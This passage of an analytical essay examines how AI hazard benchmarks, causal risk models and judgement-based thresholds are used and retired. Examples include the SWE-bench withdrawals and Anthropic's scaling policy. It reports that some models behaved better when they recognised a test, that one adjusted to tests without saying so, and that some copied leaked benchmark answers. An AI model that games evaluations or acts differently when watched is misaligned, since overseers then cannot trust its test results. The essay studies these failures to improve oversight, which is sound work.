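In both of its December 2025 papers, SaferAI leaves testing its models against real outcomes to future work. It hopes to register predictions before other researchers run uplift studies on cyber attacks, then compare those predictions with the results. It also proposes using security companies' data on attacks. One of its models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both lock and steal a victim's data. Security companies should notice a rise that large, so their data could clearly show that the model is wrong.

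Even then, it would be hard to say what caused a change, because AI capabilities and criminal methods are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues recommend tracking the best open models separately from the best closed ones, since criminals can use them in different ways.

In SaferAI's nine scenarios, attempts per attacker were never the main reason the expected loss changed. The AI estimators predicted that limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest would hold attackers back. But in autumn 2026, Britain's NCSC described faster, more persistent attacks, which is early evidence that each attacker may be making more attempts. The description doesn't include counts per attacker, so it is only a reason to revisit the estimate.

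The closest thing to a scored forecast comes from biology. Experts and forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did in Active Site's trial. This was only one forecast about one generation of models, but it concerned the kind of quantity that Righetti's estimate depends on.

The final estimate of epidemic risk is almost impossible to check in the same way. The probability of a decade without an epidemic is 90% if the yearly chance is 1%, and 98.5% if it is 0.15%, so a quiet decade is little evidence for one figure over the other. It would take about 300 quiet years to reject the 1% figure at the usual 95% confidence level. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No outcome could have shown whether that single forecast at even odds was good or bad. In practice, researchers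 can check only the earlier steps, where they can run trials.

### Evidence from inside the model

In AI research, "mechanistic" evidence usually means evidence about how a model works internally. A causal risk model describes the AI system by its test score, while interpretability researchers study the system's internal computations. They record the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as one that might appear when the model represents its situation as a test. Researchers can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is better evidence that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour.

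So far, this work has mainly helped developers decide how far to trust their conduct tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, which showed that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. The later study of Mythos used the same kind of evidence to show that the model adjusted its behaviour to tests without mentioning them.

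Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 anyway, after considering the internal evidence as part of a broader assessment. No developer appears to have set a threshold that such evidence must meet before a model's release, and choosing one would be hard. A probe is itself a proxy, and it may respond to exam-style wording instead of the model's recognition of a test, much as the X-ray system responded to chest drains. Outsiders also usually can't repeat the work, because it requires access to the model's internal computations.

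Internal evidence could still improve a causal model of unauthorised actions by AI agents. One of the most important inputs to that causal model is how often an agent misbehaves when it treats the situation as real, and ordinary tests measure this badly if the agent detects them. Internal evidence would help much less with deliberate misuse. A probe might show that an AI model contains the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw, but the expected loss also depends on how many criminals have access to the model and whether their targets have fixed the flaw.

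## When should a proxy be retired?

Retiring a proxy means no longer using it to settle a decision, even if people still report the number. Researchers who agree that benchmark scores are weak evidence of hazard still disagree about what to do with them. Some want to keep the scores as estimates and check them against occasional trials. Others would use them only to decide which models to study, or would replace them with causal risk models.

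### Three positions

The case for keeping scores as estimates is that release decisions can't wait for better evidence. SecureBio broadly takes this view, as does the METR author who proposed half-yearly laboratory trials. An estimate based on a score and the last trial will be rough, but a company that refused to use it would still have to decide whether to release its model, with less information.

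People who would use scores only as triggers reply that a test can justify starting an investigation even if it can't justify ending one. Anthropic's experience in biology supports them. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2026) says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported Active Site's laboratory trial, but says the results remain ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

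Supporters of causal risk models, such as Murray and colleagues, want the judgements behind a threshold written down so that others can correct them. A causal model can also include safeguards, so it can produce different risk estimates for two products built on the same AI model.

Much of the disagreement is about cost and speed. A trial costs millions of dollars, which is a serious obstacle for a university or a small developer but a weak excuse for a company like Anthropic, whose latest funding round raised $65 billion. No company can make cells grow faster, though, so trial results will usually describe an older model. Supporters of calibrated scores think those results can be carried forward to newer models, and supporters of triggers mostly don't. Several trials using the same tasks with successive models would help settle this by showing whether a given score continues to correspond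 to the same uplift.

They also differ on how far to trust experts. In the Cybench study, experts who saw the same test results disagreed sharply about a criminal's chance of success. It is fair to question what their estimates add to a risk model, but using scores only as triggers also requires expert judgement, because somebody has to decide what the closer study found.

These positions are partly compatible, because a company could use a benchmark to choose models for study, a trial to check the benchmark, and a causal model to choose safeguards. They conflict most over whether the company can clear a new model for release based on a calibrated score.

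### A decision rule

A regulator or company should replace a proxy when the expected loss it causes exceeds that of the best available alternative plus the cost of switching. If h is the share of models that are hazardous, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, the expected loss per model is

loss = h × (share of hazardous models missed) × M + (1 − h) × (share of safe models flagged) × F

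The invented benchmark catches 90% of hazardous models and clears 80% of safe ones. An alternative test might catch 97% and clear 70%. If 10% of models are hazardous and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the benchmark's errors are as bad as 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18 false alarms per model, on average. The table compares this with the alternative test and with using no test.

| Policy | Loss per model, 10% hazardous | Loss per model, 50% hazardous |
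|---|---|---|
| Current benchmark | 1.18 | 5.10 |
| Alternative test | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| Saving from switching | 0.61 | 3.45 |
| No test, release every model | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| No test, restrict every model | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The alternative gives more false alarms, but it is better because it misses fewer hazardous models. Switching has costs, such as building the new test, training staff and losing the ability to compare new results with old ones. If those costs came to 100 units, the switch would recover them after about 164 models at the lower hazard rate and 29 at the higher one. If the new test also cost one unit more per model to run, it would be worth using only at the higher rate.

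The conclusion doesn't require an exact value for M. When 10% of models are hazardous, the alternative gives better results if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. When M is 100, it gives better results if more than about 1.4% of models are hazardous.

But the best available alternative may be to stop clearing models altogether. When half of models are hazardous, restricting every one of them loses 0.50 units per model, less than a third of the loss from the better test. The better test would still improve on the old one, but neither would be good enough to justify releasing models. This assumes that restricting every model does no more harm than the same number of separate false alarms, which may underestimate the harm of a blanket restriction that lasts for years.

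### Signs that a proxy should lose a job

Nobody can measure these inputs precisely. For example, reliably telling a 90% catch rate from a 97% one would take roughly 200 models already known to be hazardous. But regulators can watch for events that suggest the losses have grown.

| Job | Evidence that the proxy should lose it |
|---|---|
| Triggering closer study | Nearly every new model crosses the threshold, or one below it proves dangerous |
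| Ruling out a capability | New models score close to people who have the skill, or better elicitation lifts a cleared model over the threshold |
| Ranking models | The leading scores are within each other's margins of error, or rewording the questions changes the order |
| Estimating the size of a risk | Results of trials or incidents repeatedly fall outside the predicted range |

How many failed predictions to tolerate depends on what the proxy is used for. If it is used to clear models, one cleared model that turns out to be dangerous is enough reason to stop clearing others until someone knows why it passed. If it is used to estimate risk, more misses are tolerable. When forecasts come with 90% ranges, a sound method will miss at least once in five independent forecasts about 41% of the time, but it will miss three or more times less than 1% of the time.

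Evidence of gaming should count mainly against the result that developers want. If a developer has trained its model to fail questions about dangerous biology, low scores are no longer evidence that the model is safe. A high score is still a reason to look closer, since few developers would try to make their model appear more dangerous.

A proxy can also stay accurate but become irrelevant. For example, a good test of how well a chatbot coaches beginners would become irrelevant if attackers started using laboratory robots. A proxy with no new faults can also be retired because someone has developed a better one.

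It helps to write down the conditions for retiring a proxy before any model is close to the threshold. Otherwise, a company can dismiss a test as flawed because the result is inconvenient.

### Demoting, repairing and running two tests

Demotion makes sense when a score is still good enough for a less demanding use. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reaching the threshold had automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that these abilities didn't need the stricter safeguards, so it made the threshold a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation and faster preparation. This may have been right, but Anthropic was loosening a rule that applied to itself.

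Repairing a benchmark makes sense when the faults are in identifiable questions and the rest are sound. Repair won't help if models have memorised the answers, and a repaired benchmark can still have faults the repairers missed.

If a successor is promising but unproven, evaluators can run both tests for a while. In the example with 10% hazardous models, suppose the tests' errors are independent and a model must pass both. Together the tests would catch 99.7% of hazardous models and clear 56% of safe ones, for a loss of 0.43 units per model, which is lower than the loss from using the alternative alone. But if every hazardous model that passes the alternative also passes the old benchmark, keeping the benchmark adds only false alarms, and the loss rises to about 0.70. Running both would give some evidence about which case holds. It would also connect the new scores to the old records, as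 seismologists did when they changed magnitude scales.

Retiring a proxy without replacing it can be worse than keeping it. In the example, using the flawed benchmark loses 1.18 units per model. Dropping it loses 10 if every model is then released, but 0.90 if every model is restricted. The effect depends on what the rule requires when there is no test. Developers can usually release a model unless something stops them, so a rule that doesn't cover this case will tend to permit release. A regulator that retires a test should therefore specify the default at the same time.

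### Two coding benchmarks withdrawn in one year

OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks in 2026, and the two cases show how hard it is to choose a successor. The first, SWE-benchVerified, had a safety purpose from the start. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety policy. Anthropic also used a hard subset of the benchmark in its autonomy tests, according to the contents list of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

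SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 original problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that required a function name that wasn't in the instructions.

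That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the real ceiling. (The audit looked only at problems that gave o3 trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set.)

The answers had also leaked. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the relevant software's release notes.

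Unfair questions make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable, and the two errors don't reliably cancel out. In a danger test, unfair questions are the worse fault because they could let a hazardous model pass.

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, until it could build something better. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the same four models led on both benchmarks but scored considerably lower on the new one, which left more room for improvement. A rule with a fixed threshold would still have needed a new threshold, because the same score meant something different on each test.

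OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited the 731 tasks and retracted its recommendation in July. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). An independent audit of the whole set, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

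Some broken tasks have tests so lax that wrong answers pass. Excluding those, OpenAI's counts suggest that about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks reject correct work. A programmer who solved every task except that quarter would score around 75%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Either some of those tasks were unfair rather than impossible and the model guessed what their tests required, or it had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

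OpenAI was right to withdraw both recommendations, but it should have audited the successor as thoroughly as the original before recommending it. In February it checked SWE-Bench Pro for leaked answers and found fewer than in the original, but it missed the faulty tasks. Five months later it named no replacement and said only that it hoped experienced programmers would write new benchmarks for the purpose. A company with many other tests can tolerate that gap, but a law that had named SWE-Bench Pro would have been left with a threshold based on a faulty test.

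Other organisations don't have to follow such a withdrawal. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still reports scores on the older benchmark, with the label "Flawed". This seems a sensible way to keep the historical record, as long as people who copy the scores copy the label too.

### Revision clauses in the law

Legislators expected their compute thresholds to become outdated. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which don't need a new law but can be blocked by the European Parliament or the member states' governments.

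California's SB 53 relies on scheduled reviews. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The Department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a new definition covers them, which favours simple measures like compute over those that require a finished model.

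It would be better to combine the European arrangement, which allows faster changes, with the Californian one, which makes the question harder to forget. Neither law specifies what evidence would show that compute had stopped working as a filter. A review could start by listing any models below the threshold that later proved dangerous and counting how many above it concerned evaluators.

SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks each year. If they make a material change, they must publish it with a justification within 30 days. These requirements matter more as companies move from fixed scores towards judgement, because the framework then determines who judges and on what evidence.

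### Anthropic's move towards judgement

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from each dangerous capability. Anthropic explained in its changelog that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Benchmarks were a major way of ruling capabilities out until models began to score too high on them. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule out its next autonomy threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16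 employees. It also said that the model had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so they could no longer be used to track progress.

The survey illustrates why critics find judgement hard to audit. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that five had initially given answers suggesting that the model might meet it within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic contacted those five and said that they had misread the question or changed their minds. One of the five never directly answered the question.

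The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they each saw a 40% chance or a 1% chance. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and months of public use with no credible sign that the model was automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published argument didn't establish it.

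Anthropic had also limited the damage from a possible mistake. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the autonomy threshold, Anthropic would have needed stricter security, which was already in place, and a written case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It prepared a sabotage risk report to that standard anyway, because ruling out the threshold had become "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). When a test stops working and there is no replacement, acting as if the model had crossed the threshold is a good default, at least when the safeguards are practical.

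Version 3.0 of the policy, published later that month, made the change more general. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that consider capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together. For the whole industry, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a risk is contained, instead of following a set list of controls. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

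For now, Anthropic mostly decides for itself. Its policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to assess the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases. METR's review was a pilot, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to leave out the veto.

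Critics differ on how bad this is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a two-part review of the system card, agrees with the decision to release the model but thinks the formal tests no longer reveal much and the system for making such decisions has broken down, though he considers every other developer's system worse. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the Risk Reports as more transparent, though they still depend largely on what the company chooses to report. GovAI would rather have a company admit its limits than retain commitments it won't honor, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

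Unlike a fixed score, judgement can take account of unexpected evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cyber evaluations. No benchmark in its old rules would have recorded those incidents. But neither label has a number or range attached, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

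The revision also affects earlier decisions. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its assessment partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. If that judgement was too favourable, the comparison provides weaker support for the Opus 5 assessment.

Thresholds based on judgement can also change while models approach them. In late May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of the ability to help create novel chemical or biological weapons. In June, it judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of the system card, *Claude Fable 5*. The new definition may well be better, and Anthropic announced the change publicly, but an outsider would still want to know how the model would have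 fared under the old one. A developer that revises a threshold should therefore publish the result under both definitions.

Anyone can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, which may take an afternoon. Reviewing an argument takes longer. METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Evidence can therefore still arrive late when judgement replaces scores, and someone also has to find reviewers who have enough access and are independent of the company.
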